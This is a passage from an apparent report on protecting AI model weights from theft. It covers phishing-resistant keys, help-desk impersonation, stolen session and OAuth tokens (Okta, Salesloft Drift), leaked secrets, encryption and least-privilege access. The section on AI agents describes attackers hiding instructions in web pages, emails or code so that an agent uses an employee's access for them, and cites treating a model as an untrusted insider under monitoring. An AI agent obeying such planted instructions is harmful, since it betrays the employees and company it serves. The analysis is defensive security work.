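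MFA wasn't assigned to these accounts at random. Organisations that turn it on probably also take more care over other things, which may explain some of the difference. A second part of the study avoids much of this problem by looking only at accounts whose passwords had already leaked. In the 7,861 accounts with MFA where an attacker had tried the leaked password, MFA blocked the attacker 98.6 percent of the time. Text messages failed in 1.66 percent of cases, compared with just under 1 percent for Microsoft's authenticator app. The study has no figure for hardware keys.

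A failure rate of 1.44 percent is excellent for one account, but a criminal group attacking a company needs to get into only one employee's account. If the group has the passwords of 50 employees and each attempt has an independent 1.44 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 52 percent. The real figure could be lower, because the company may block further attempts after the first few. It could also be higher, because Microsoft's 1.44 percent is an average over all kinds of attackers, many of whom probably got the password from a bulk leak and gave up quickly.

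The Microsoft results broadly agree with Google's from four years earlier, including the weaker performance of text messages. Both sets of data are old, and relaying codes has become easier since then. RAND cites a 2023 report that criminals were increasingly using EvilProxy, a ready-made phishing kit, against executives. Buyers of such kits don't need to know how to build the relay. The percentages for codes and prompts reflect attacks in 2018 and 2022, so they probably overstate what those methods would stop today. FIDO keys block these kits just as they block other fake sites.

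### The attacks on Twilio and Cloudflare

On August 8, 2022, Twilio, which provides messaging and phone services to other businesses, disclosed that attackers had got into its systems. The attackers had tricked employees into believing they needed to change their company passwords, according to TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare scuppers Twilio-like cyber attack with hardware keys*. The next day, Cloudflare (2022), an internet infrastructure company, reported that a very similar phishing attack against it had failed.

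On July 20, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received text messages in less than a minute. The messages linked to a copy of Cloudflare's Okta sign-in page. Okta was the company's identity provider, a central service that verifies users' identities for other systems. The attacker had registered a domain combining the names Cloudflare and Okta less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring of new domains to detect it.

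Three employees entered their usernames and passwords. The fake site immediately sent these to the attacker through the messaging service Telegram, and would then have prompted the employees for a one-time code. But every Cloudflare employee had to use a FIDO2 security key, rather than a code, for every application. The logs recorded attempts to sign in with the correct passwords, which failed because the attacker could not supply the second factor.

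The companies differed in more than their sign-in methods, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Cloudflare also sells some of the products it credits with helping. Still, the logs are more informative than a comparison of outcomes alone, because they show that the attacker had obtained the right passwords for those three accounts by deception and that the key stopped the sign-in. Cloudflare added that it had seen no successful phishing attack since introducing the keys.

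After the code page, the fake site also started a download that included AnyDesk, a remote-control program. If an employee had installed it, the attacker might have been able to use a computer where the employee was already signed in, and a key would not have prevented that. No employee got that far. Cloudflare believes the security software on its laptops would have blocked the installation, but the attack did not test this.

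### What training adds once staff have keys

SL2 requires regular security training and practice phishing attacks as well as keys. The best evidence on whether training makes people less likely to fall for phishing comes from a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Ho, Mirian and colleagues presented the trial in May 2025 in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent staff ten different simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicked on the link failed.

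The researchers divided staff at random into five groups. Four received training immediately after falling for an email: a page of general advice, an interactive exercise, or a version of either that used the email itself. The fifth, a control group, saw only an ordinary error page. Without that group, a switch to less convincing emails could easily have looked like progress, because some emails got clicks from 1 or 2 percent of recipients and others from 30 percent.

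Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2 percent. The annual security course made no detectable difference, as people who had completed it recently were no less likely to click than people who had completed it months before. One likely reason is that few people paid attention to the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished the interactive version were 19 percent less likely to fail a later test, but people who choose to finish training may already be more careful, so the training may not have caused the difference.

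*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, found an even worse result. It covered about 14,000 employees of a large company over 15 months. After clicking, 801 people who received training went on to fall for two or more emails, compared with 647 who received none. According to Ho and colleagues, a later and smaller study by the same group found some benefit from training. The benefit was no larger than that of an email warning staff about the consequences of failing again, which suggests that a reminder may help as much as training.

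Earlier laboratory studies were more positive about training, and staff at an AI company may well be better than hospital workers at reading a web address. But they would have to be much better for it to matter. In a company of 1,000 people, an email as effective as the most successful one in the hospital trial would get about 300 clicks. If training helped as much as Ho and colleagues measured, about 280 or more people would still click, and an attacker may need only one of them to enter a password and a code. Attackers can also improve their emails. RAND cites a 2021 test in which AI-written phishing emails outperformed human-written ones, and AI models have become far better writers since.

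Training was worst at teaching employees to recognise fake sites. Security keys make that skill much less important, because the browser and the key reject fake sites automatically. Training still has some use against attacks that keys don't cover, such as a malicious download or a phone call from someone pretending to be a colleague. There is less evidence about how well it works against these attacks, because the hospital trial counted clicks on links in emails.

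Training people to report attacks may be more useful than training them to spot every one. Cloudflare teaches all staff to send anything suspicious to a security team that works around the clock, even though more than 90 percent of the reports turn out to be harmless. In July 2022, employees began reporting the text messages within about a minute. Two minutes later, the security team confirmed that the domain was blocked on company devices, and it reset the stolen passwords within 50 minutes of the first message. The company did not reprimand the three employees who had entered their passwords. This approach works even if only a few employees recognise an attack, whereas phishing training usually aims for nobody to be fooled.

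### Cost, lost keys and weaker alternatives

Security keys generally sell for tens of dollars each. Buying two for each of 1,000 employees would cost less than $200,000, which is very little for a company that spends many millions on training a model. Connecting older software to the new sign-in system and helping people when something goes wrong probably cost more than the keys. Cloudflare reports that it required keys even for its older applications, using a tool that it also sells.

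Keys are also less convenient. Among Google users who had two-factor sign-in turned on, Doerfler and colleagues found that 67 percent of security-key requests succeeded, compared with 75 to 82 percent for the phone-based methods. The keys worked almost every time people tried them, so the other requests seem to have failed because people didn't have the key with them or chose another method. People can also be without their phones. In a separate experiment that Thomas and Moscicki describe, 38 percent of users did not have access to their phone when Google asked them to use it. A company can reduce the inconvenience by giving each person a spare key, or by using laptops with a built-in chip that does the same job.

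A lost key is a small risk, because whoever finds it would also need the owner's password or the key's PIN. NIST requires a key to disable itself after at most ten wrong PINs in a row, and requires a way to cancel it as soon as its owner reports it missing. The way the company replaces lost keys is a greater danger, because attackers will target the help desk rather than the key if a caller can get a new one by telling a convincing story.

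The most serious objection is that some sites accept security keys but still offer a weaker way to sign in. Suppose an employee has a key, but the company's sign-in page also has a link for using a code instead. A fake page can leave out the key and ask for a code, perhaps with a message that security keys are temporarily unavailable. The attacker then chooses the code option on the real site and never has to break the key's cryptography. At Google, Thomas and Moscicki found that targeted phishing caught no users who *exclusively* used security keys, so their result doesn't cover people who could also sign in with a code.

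An application can meet AAL2, NIST's middle level, by offering a phishing-resistant option, even if most people ignore it and type in codes that can be phished. AAL3 requires everyone who signs in at that level to use a phishing-resistant method. A company that wants this protection has to remove codes and prompts from important accounts, and accept that some employees will occasionally be locked out until somebody can verify their identity.

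SL2 leaves some room for the same mistake. RAND requires keys for sensitive interactions, but email, chat and other everyday systems can keep using the codes that SL1 allows. An attacker who phishes a code to get into an employee's email cannot open the weights directly, but might find stored passwords there or write to an administrator from a genuine company address. Cloudflare required a key for every application, which is more than SL2 requires, so a company that uses keys only for its most sensitive systems might not have fared as well against the same attack.

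## How do attackers get in without defeating the sign-in?

A security key protects only the moment of sign-in, so an attacker who can't get past it can try other routes. One is the company's process for deciding whose key is whose, and another is the session token that takes the key's place after sign-in. Attackers can also target the sign-ins between programs, which happen with nobody there to touch a key. Cloudflare's keys defeated a phishing attack in 2022, but in August 2025 an intruder stole customer data from the company without needing any employee's password or key.

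### What one sign-in opens

With single sign-on, applications rely on the identity provider to check passwords and keys. When an employee opens the company's code store, the store sends the browser to the identity provider, which checks the password and key and returns a signed statement identifying the employee. The store verifies the signature and issues a session token. The identity provider also sorts staff into groups, such as "research" or "finance", and each application gives a group a role, or set of permissions. An employee who changes teams loses the old permissions and gains the new ones in one step, provided someone updates the groups.

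RAND asks for single sign-on at SL1 to reduce the number of ways into a company's systems. Suppose a company requires security keys everywhere except on an old internal wiki with its own password page. An attacker who has a password an employee reused can get into the wiki and read whatever engineers have pasted there. Putting the wiki behind single sign-on makes the key compulsory there too, as long as the company also turns off the old password page.

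The drawback of single sign-on is that a break-in at the identity provider can expose every application that relies on it. An attacker who becomes an administrator there can register a new key for any employee or add an account to any group, and every application will accept the change. According to RAND, a 2022 breach of Okta, which sells identity services to thousands of companies, gave the criminal group Lapsus$ a way into 366 of them. The group had reached Okta through one of its vendors. In the Storm-0558 case, attackers obtained a cryptographic key that let them forge sign-in tokens for Microsoft's Outlook, and used these to open accounts at dozens of organisations. Single sign-on is still worth having, because one well-protected sign-in system is easier to defend than a hundred neglected ones. But the identity provider's administrators need about as much protection as the people who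 can read the weights.

Applications also need access to each other. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one application limited access to another without sharing a password. If a scheduling assistant needs to read someone's calendar, the user approves this on the calendar provider's own page, and the provider gives the assistant an access token. The token covers only certain actions, called its scope, and may expire within an hour. Often the assistant also gets a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens for weeks or months.

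Programs that don't act for a particular user have their own accounts, called service accounts. These programs often sign in with an API key, a long secret string that may never expire. In their usual form, API keys, OAuth tokens and session tokens work for anyone who presents them.

### Persuading the help desk

An employee who loses a security key often calls the help desk, which cancels the old key and lets the employee register another. An attacker can call and pretend to be the employee. If the help desk asks only for an employee number and a manager's name, the attacker may find both on a networking site or in data from an earlier breach. The attacker then registers their own key, which the real site accepts.

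Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) describes callers who used this method to get help desks to reset the sign-in of senior administrators. Okta recommends that help-desk staff not be able to reset the most privileged accounts. Even a very convincing caller then can't get the help desk to reset one.

For everyone else, the company needs a way to verify identity that doesn't depend on the missing key. The help desk can hang up and call the number in the staff records, although this fails if the attacker has taken over the number. A manager can confirm the request on a video call, but AI tools can now imitate voices and faces. Asking the employee to come to an office with identity documents is much safer and reasonable for the few people with access to weights. After any reset, the company should alert the employee using contact details already on record, end all open sessions and withhold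 sensitive access for a day or so.

All this is inconvenient, but spare keys make resets rarer because people who have one can replace a lost key without calling anybody. RAND's lists for SL1 and SL2 contain no rule for verifying someone who asks for a reset.

### Stolen sessions and the 2023 Okta breach

Criminals use malicious programs called infostealers to copy session tokens from browsers on infected computers, then load the tokens into their own browsers. Sometimes they don't need to infect the victim's computer, because a copy of the token is stored elsewhere.

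An attacker used stolen session tokens against Okta's customers in 2023. Some customers with technical problems had sent Okta's support staff HAR files, which are recordings of a browser's traffic and can include its session token. Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, wrote in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023) that the attacker had access to these files from September 28 to October 17. The attacker opened files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1 percent of Okta's customers, and used tokens from them to take over sessions at five.

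The attacker got in with a service account that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that profile, which Okta did not control. Bradbury thinks the attacker most likely got them by breaking into the employee's personal Google account or a personal device.

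Okta's customers noticed the intrusion before Okta did. The password company 1Password reported suspicious activity on September 29, a day after the intrusion began, but Okta suspected that 1Password had fallen for phishing or malware. BeyondTrust, another security company, reported a problem on October 2. Okta searched its logs for people opening files through support cases, but the attacker had gone straight to a separate list of files, which produced a different kind of log entry. The investigators therefore missed the downloads for 14 days. On October 13 BeyondTrust supplied an internet address the attacker had used, which led Okta to the service account. Okta disabled the account on October 17, 18 days after the first report.

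Okta's support system was separate from its main service, as the company stressed in its first public notice, Bradbury's *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (2023). The separation didn't protect the five customers, because files in the support system contained working tokens for the main service. An AI company might make the same mistake if it kept its weights on an isolated server but its engineers pasted credentials for that server into support tickets.

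Okta afterwards blocked personal Google profiles on its laptops. It also tied administrators' sessions to their network location, so they have to sign in again if their network changes, and offered customers the same feature. This would probably stop a thief on another continent from using a stolen session, but not one who had got onto the administrator's office network.

Tying the session to the device is stronger. The browser keeps a private number in the laptop's protected chip, and the service regularly requires a fresh signature made with it. A token copied to another machine soon stops working because the thief can't produce the signature. Malicious software on the original laptop can still use the session there, so the company also needs to allow access only from managed devices, which it can monitor and cut off. Short sessions add only limited protection, because an attacker with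 an automated tool can do a lot in an hour. SL2's fresh key check for sensitive actions protects the weights better, because a stolen session alone doesn't pass it.

### Approving the attacker's request

An attacker can also ask an employee to grant access. In one version, the employee receives a link to an application with a harmless name, such as "Document Viewer", which requests permission to read their files. The employee signs in on the genuine page with their security key and clicks "allow". The key's defence against fake sites doesn't help, because every site involved is real. The attacker's application now has an OAuth token, which may keep working after the employee changes their password.

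Another version exploits device codes, which exist for equipment such as televisions, where typing a password is awkward. The television shows a short code, and the user enters it on a laptop or phone to sign the television in. If an employee enters a code supplied by an attacker, they sign in the attacker's machine.

Training could help people spot such requests, but the trials of phishing training give little reason to rely on it. A company can do better by letting staff connect only applications that the security team has approved, and by turning off device codes for every account that doesn't need them. The team should also review existing approvals, because an application that was harmless when an employee approved it may now have a new owner.

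### The supplier's copy of the token: Salesloft Drift

Attackers can also get in through approved applications. Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to answer visitors' questions. Many of these companies had used OAuth tokens to connect it to Salesforce, where they stored customer records. Salesloft, which owned Drift, stored the tokens, so an intruder at Salesloft could use them to enter the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of other companies.

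Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, to investigate, and published the findings in Salesloft's *Trust Center*. From March to June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The attacker downloaded code and added a guest user. According to Mandiant's final summary, the attacker used GitHub access tokens to search for secrets and copied secrets from the settings of running programs. The attacker then entered Drift's system on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' OAuth tokens. In September, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account. The final summary doesn't include the source of the GitHub tokens either.

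Between August 8 and August 18, the attacker used the stolen OAuth tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. In Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found no flaw in Salesforce itself. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The attacker searched the exported data for passwords and cloud access keys, and Larsen and colleagues concluded that collecting credentials was the main aim. The attacker also used Drift's email tokens to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

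Cloudflare (2025) reports that an attacker first entered its Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days working out what it contained. On August 17, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the evidence. Cloudflare later found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

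Cloudflare could not have responded in time, because it did not yet know about the breach. Salesloft cancelled the tokens on August 20. In a notice that day, it asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Cloudflare heard from Salesforce and Salesloft on August 23, six days after the theft.

Okta was also a Drift customer, and the attacker tried a stolen token there as well. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that the attempt failed because the company's Salesforce account accepted the token only from a list of approved internet addresses. Okta sells identity products and has an interest in showing that its security works, but such a restriction would stop a thief who could not also send requests from Drift's own servers. CyberScoop reported that few companies use these restrictions because staff have to set them up by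 hand with help from every supplier. In late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier, and used them against Salesforce customers in the same way, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*.

Narrower access would also have reduced the damage, since a chatbot that records sales enquiries has no obvious need to read support cases. Cloudflare now advises giving each outside application the least access it needs and replacing its credentials often, and it began replacing the secrets for its own connected services every week. An AI company should be especially careful about any supplier whose product connects to its code or cloud storage. The supplier review that SL2 requires is useful, but the company itself can decide how much access a stolen token would give.

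### Keys left in code

The Salesloft attacker searched code for secrets because developers often leave them there. A developer who is testing a program may paste an API key into it to save time, then upload the code with the key still inside. Deleting the key from the latest version leaves it in the earlier versions that GitHub keeps, and possibly in other people's copies of the project, called forks.

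In November 2025 the security company Wiz searched for such secrets at 50 leading private AI companies. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found that 65 percent of those with a presence on GitHub, according to SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub*, had leaked verified secrets there. Wiz searched more places than most scanners do, including old versions, deleted forks and developers' personal projects. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* reported that one company with no public projects and only 14 members had leaked secrets, while another with 60 public projects had leaked none. A company that checks only its official projects could easily miss a key in an employee's personal one.

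Wiz has a commercial interest in the result, since *Secrets Found. Owners Identified. Issues Fixed* (Sukonik and Ghalleb, 2025) advertises its product for finding and fixing exposed secrets. A company that leaked one minor key also counts the same toward the 65 percent as a company that leaked a disastrous one. But at least one of the leaks was directly relevant to model weights. SC Media reported that a single access token for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, exposed nearly 1,000 private models belonging to an unnamed company. The token was in a deleted fork. There is no report that anyone used it to copy the models, and they may have been small, but a thief could have copied them without phishing anyone or breaking into a server.

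Secret scanning software looks for strings that resemble keys, ideally before code leaves the developer's laptop. Companies still have to cancel any key that has already leaked, and many evidently don't. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that more than 64 percent of the leaked credentials it had found valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, and its figure overstates how often companies ignore leaks in general, because the sample leaves out keys that their owners cancelled before the first test. GitGuardian also found that for 46 percent of critical secrets, software cannot automatically confirm whether the secret works, so a team that deals only with confirmed secrets will leave many critical ones unaddressed.

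A better solution is to have no permanent key to leak. With a short-lived workload identity, the cloud platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity to other services, as an identity provider does for a person. The program receives a token that lasts perhaps an hour and requests another when it needs one. If a developer publishes the token by accident, it is useless by the next day. An attacker who takes over the running program can still request tokens in its name, so the program's permissions must also be narrow. Older software and outside suppliers may accept only permanent keys, which the company should keep in a dedicated secrets store and replace on a schedule.

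### Zero trust and RAND's three stages

Several of these attacks worked because a system trusted whatever had passed an earlier check. Zero trust is the principle that a system should evaluate each request by who is making it, from which device and for what purpose, and should not trust a request just because it comes from the company's network. The US cybersecurity agency CISA based its Zero Trust Maturity Model for federal agencies on this principle, and issued the second version in April 2023. The model covers identity, devices, networks, applications and data, and has four stages, called Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal. RAND matches the first three to SL1, SL2 and SL3.

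| RAND level | CISA stage | Sign-in | Permissions | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Traditional | Passwords or MFA | Permanent, with periodic review | No check needed before access |
| SL2 | Initial | MFA, plus signals such as location | Expire, with automated review | Some devices must report their condition |
| SL3 | Advanced | Phishing-resistant MFA, being extended to everyone | Granted for a session and a particular need | Access depends on verified information about the device |

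Most organisations start at the Traditional stage. A company can meet it with passwords alone, so it adds nothing to the MFA that SL1 already requires. The Initial stage adds more protection, mainly because permissions expire.

RAND doesn't justify each pairing, but its experts named zero trust as one of the fundamentals that matter most at SL2 and above. The step up to Advanced fits RAND's assumption at SL3 that an attacker may already have unexpected access. A sign-in check doesn't stop an insider or a thief with a valid session, so the company has to rely on later checks. A company at SL2 may not have those checks, even though a criminal could buy a stolen session without the skill or patience that RAND associates with OC3.

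### AI agents with staff credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out tasks by itself, such as editing code or answering email. It needs access to other systems, and the quickest way to provide that is to let it use an employee's own sessions and keys. The agent can then do anything the employee can. RAND's SL1 forbids people to share accounts, but an agent working under an employee's name has much the same effect, because the access records may not distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.

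Agents also leave more credentials exposed. GitGuardian warns that a developer's machine is itself a risk when it holds credentials for many systems. Many agents connect to other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose configuration files often contain keys. In 2025 GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in such files on public GitHub pages, according to a 2026 summary by daily.dev, a news site for developers. GitGuardian also found secrets in 3.2 percent of code changes made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5 percent overall. The tool may not have caused the difference, since its users may be less experienced or may be writing programs that need more keys.

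An attacker can misuse an employee's access through an AI agent without stealing a password or causing a suspicious sign-in. The agent reads web pages, emails and other people's code, and an attacker can hide instructions in any of these. If the agent follows them, it may use the employee's access on the attacker's behalf. Google DeepMind's plan *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) treats the AI system as an untrusted insider and calls for access controls and monitoring. These are meant mostly to protect against a model with harmful goals of its own, but they also limit what an attacker can do through a model that has been tricked.

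Each agent should have its own identity, with short-lived credentials that cover only the current task. An agent that fixes bugs in a website needs access to part of the code store, but not to the weights. A separate program can hold the credentials and add them to approved requests, so the agent never sees them and cannot reveal them. For sensitive actions, SL2's fresh key check already requires a person to touch a key, which stops an agent from acting alone. But someone whose agent asks for approval every few minutes may start touching the key without reading the request.

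## How should weights be stored, and who should be able to reach them?

If most accounts at an AI company can read the weights, an intruder who steals a login session can probably read them too. A company can make theft harder, even if some phishing emails succeed, by keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people and programs read them.

### Where the copies are

RAND considers five settings in which a company has to protect a leading model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, the public service, and installations run by other organisations. Each setting usually needs its own copy of the weights.

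Copies of the weights build up during training because the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights, so that a hardware failure does not waste weeks of work. A 90-day run that saves every six hours leaves 360 checkpoints if nobody deletes any, and the last few are nearly as good as the finished model. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in training, so a thief who takes an earlier checkpoint may not have to remove any refusals. Shah and colleagues expect attackers to target the finished weights first, but they want protection at every stage.

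Researchers copy the finished model to their own servers for experiments and evaluations. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, often produces another full-sized version. The public service may run on hundreds of machines that all load the weights, sometimes in compressed form. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only four bits per weight. Compressing a one-terabyte model from 16 bits per weight to four would shrink it to 250 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in about half an hour at one gigabit per second. Backups may keep all these versions long after someone has deleted the originals.

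Other copies are on machines the developer doesn't own, such as those of a cloud provider or a large customer. Developers may also share weights with academic researchers, outside testers and companies that want early access, as Meta and Mistral did before their leaks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely and its source harder to identify.

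### What SL1 and SL2 require

RAND's two baseline levels differ more on the handling of copies and keys than on the encryption itself.

| | SL1 | SL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Mostly standard cloud data centres, with exceptions allowed | Only servers with built-in access control and encryption |
| Encryption | At least 128-bit | At least 256-bit |
| Decryption keys | No specific rule | Kept in a key management system and released only after authentication |
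| Access | Relevant groups of employees | Relevant employees, which can include the whole development team |
| Extra copies | No specific rule | The company prevents copies that break the rules, or regularly searches for them |
| Unneeded permissions | No specific rule | The security team removes them frequently |

A 256-bit encryption key gives little more protection against criminals than a 128-bit key. A computer testing a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. A thief is much more likely to find the key in a configuration file or use an account that already has permission to decrypt, so SL2's rules about where keys are kept and who can use them are more useful than the longer key.

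RAND's detailed list requires central storage of weights only from SL3, and at SL2 it allows for untracked copies that researchers may have made. A company could therefore have 40 copies on research servers and still meet SL2, as long as every server followed the rules on encryption and access. RAND's summary of SL2, however, describes gathering all copies on a limited number of monitored systems as critical.

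A company can find stray copies by scanning its servers for files with the same digital fingerprint as the weights. This misses a copy that someone has compressed or saved in another format, because any change to a file changes its fingerprint. Scanning for unusually large files catches more accidental copies, but an insider could evade it by splitting the weights into small pieces. SL2 doesn't specify how often to search, and a company that searches once a month might leave an unprotected copy in place for weeks. Preventing people from copying the files avoids this delay.

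### How encryption at rest works

Encryption at rest means encrypting data while it is in storage. The company then needs a safe place for the key. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a common solution called envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a master key held by a separate key service encrypts the data key.

1. A program that is about to store the weights asks the key service for a data key. The service returns two versions of it, one readable and one encrypted with the master key.
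2. The program encrypts the weights with the readable version and then wipes that version from memory, as AWS's *Generate data keys* advises. It stores the encrypted version next to the encrypted weights.
3. When a server needs to load the model, it sends the encrypted data key to the key service.
4. The service checks whether that server has permission to use the master key. If it does, the service decrypts the data key and sends it back.
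5. The server decrypts the weights into its memory and runs the model.

The master key never leaves the key service's protected hardware in readable form. To replace it, a company only has to re-encrypt the small data key, not a terabyte of weights. The company can also stop a server from loading the model again by removing the server's permission, but this does not erase weights already in the server's memory.

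A thief who steals a disk from the data centre gets encrypted weights and an encrypted data key. The thief can't decrypt either without the key service, which rejects unauthorised requests. A lost backup is protected in the same way, unless someone has stored an unencrypted key with it.

Encryption may not help if a company accidentally makes a bucket (a container for files in cloud storage) public. AWS has encrypted every new file in its S3 storage service by default since January 2023. But with this default encryption, S3 automatically decrypts files for anyone with access to the bucket, as the security company Plerion (2024) points out. An attacker who finds an open bucket can therefore download readable weights.

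If the company uses a master key with its own permissions, AWS also checks whether the person requesting a file may decrypt the file's data key. A stranger fails this check even if the bucket is open. A company can truthfully say its weights are "encrypted at rest" with or without this check, but SL2 effectively requires it, because the keys must provide protection beyond ordinary access control on the files.

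Neither arrangement stops an attacker who controls a machine that is allowed to decrypt the weights. A model can't run on encrypted weights without special technology, so a server normally has a readable copy in memory. An intruder with full control of the server can copy the weights from memory, or request the data key from the key service, which would grant the request because it comes from an approved machine.

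Confidential computing could close part of this gap. It uses processors that encrypt data with built-in keys before it leaves the chip and isolate the model from other software on the machine. Shah and colleagues consider it easier to use for answering customers' questions than for training, where it makes debugging harder. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, but RAND doesn't require it until SL4.

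The technology was still incomplete in March 2026, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for resisting attacks by the most capable states. They noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a separate processor for some of their protection, and that commercial products did not claim to withstand physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* proposes developing hardware specifically to protect weights.

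### Who needs to read the files

Least privilege means that each person or program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. At SL1, a company can apply this rule with a few broad roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT. That keeps the weights away from human resources staff, but an engineer who works on the billing page may have the same access as one who trains the model.

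A company can let people run a model without letting them read its files. Someone who evaluates a model usually only needs to send it questions and see the answers, so the company can allow a serving program to load the weights and give the evaluator access only to that program. Fine-tuning can work similarly. A researcher submits data and settings, and a separate program reads the weights, trains the new version and saves it in restricted storage. The researcher gets test results and can try the new model without having the files.

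This separation fails if the researcher can also change the program's code, because a few extra lines could send the weights elsewhere. SL2's rules for sensitive access therefore cover that code too. Administrators can also have more access than their job titles suggest. Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account* warns that some management roles on Azure, its cloud platform, don't directly include access to stored data but let a user fetch the account's keys. With those keys, the user can read everything in the account.

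Permissions also tend to accumulate, because people complain when they can't open a file but probably won't notice when they can open too many. Permissions that expire solve much of this problem. A researcher might request two weeks of access, give a reason, and lose the access automatically at the end. For permanent permissions, software can compare what each account is allowed to do with what it has done in the past 90 days, and the security team can remove the permissions it hasn't used. Some rarely used permissions are needed in emergencies, so the company also needs a quick way to restore them.

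### An invented laboratory of 300 people

In an invented example, every technical employee at a company can at first read the weights, and people who move to other departments keep their access. The company then sets up separate programs for testing and fine-tuning, makes researchers' direct access temporary, and reviews everyone's permissions.

| Group | People | Able to read the weights before | Able to read them after |
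|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who test or fine-tune models | 118 | 118 | 0 |
| Debugging and interpretability researchers | 20 | 20 | 8 on a typical day |
| Engineers who maintain programs that load the weights | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Infrastructure administrators | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| People who moved to non-technical jobs | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **300** | **180** | **26** |

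SL2 might have allowed most of the original access. If all 170 technical employees counted as part of the relevant development team, the only clear violation would be that ten people kept permissions from old jobs. The company could have revoked those permissions and still left more than half its staff able to copy the model.

If an attacker takes over a random employee's account, the chance that the account can read the weights is now about 9 percent, down from 60 percent before the changes. The improvement is smaller against a group that has chosen this company, because it can use job titles on networking sites to guess who the 26 people are. It could also take over the account of one of the other 12 debugging and interpretability researchers and request temporary access, so somebody has to check that requests are genuine.

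The table covers only people, but the serving machines can also decrypt the weights. An intruder who exploits a flaw in one of those machines doesn't need any of the 26 accounts.

RAND's experts disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a large reduction unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND limits the number only at SL3. But much of the reduction in the invented company came from removing access that people weren't using or could easily do without, which should be worthwhile whichever experts are right.

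### How Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes

Careful permissions for employees don't help if someone creates a link that bypasses them. In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link for downloading them from Azure. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link gave access to the whole storage account, not just the models. The account also contained 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

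The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which works for anyone who has the link. A token's creator can choose which files it opens, what people may do with them and when it expires. This one gave full control, so a stranger could have deleted files or replaced the models with malicious versions. It was due to expire in October 2021, but someone extended it to 2051. Wiz reported it on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later, after it had been online for almost three years.

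The storage account would have looked private to anyone checking its settings. The user's own computer creates this type of token by signing it with the account's key, so Azure kept no record of it and administrators had no list of tokens to review. Canceling a token required replacing the account key, which also disabled every other token signed with it.

Microsoft (2023) said that no customer data had been exposed and that the SAS feature had no security flaw. Its scanner had found the link, but the result was wrongly marked as a false alarm. Microsoft fixed that problem and extended its scanning of public GitHub code to tokens with excessive permissions or very late expiry dates. It recommends that links give access to as little as possible and expire within an hour. Wiz objects more to the design of the tokens, because they are hard to track. Both explanations seem right, because the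 researchers made a mistake and Azure's design made it easy to miss.

Cloud providers have since made some of their defaults safer. AWS's *Heads-Up* records that new S3 buckets have blocked public access by default since April 2023. Later that year, Azure began to block anonymous access and automatic copying to other organisations' accounts by default on new storage accounts, according to *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts* (Chakraborti, 2023). Existing Azure accounts kept their old settings, so a company with years of research data still has to check them.

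These changes would not have stopped the Microsoft leak, because a request with a valid token isn't anonymous. According to Microsoft's guidance, Azure still accepts tokens signed with the account key unless the owner turns this off. Owners who do so can still use a safer kind of link that is tied to a particular user's identity and lasts at most seven days. However, turning it off can break older applications that rely on the account key, which may be why some companies leave it on. A company can avoid the worst outcome by keeping anything it shares publicly in a separate storage account that never holds weights.

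### The researchers' objection

Some researchers and engineers have a good reason to want the weight files themselves. Interpretability researchers, who study how the numbers inside a model produce its answers, may record what happens in different parts of the model, change some of the weights and see how its behaviour changes. Engineers debugging a failed training run may have to search the weights for values that have become far too large. Both groups often don't know what they need to look at until they have started looking.

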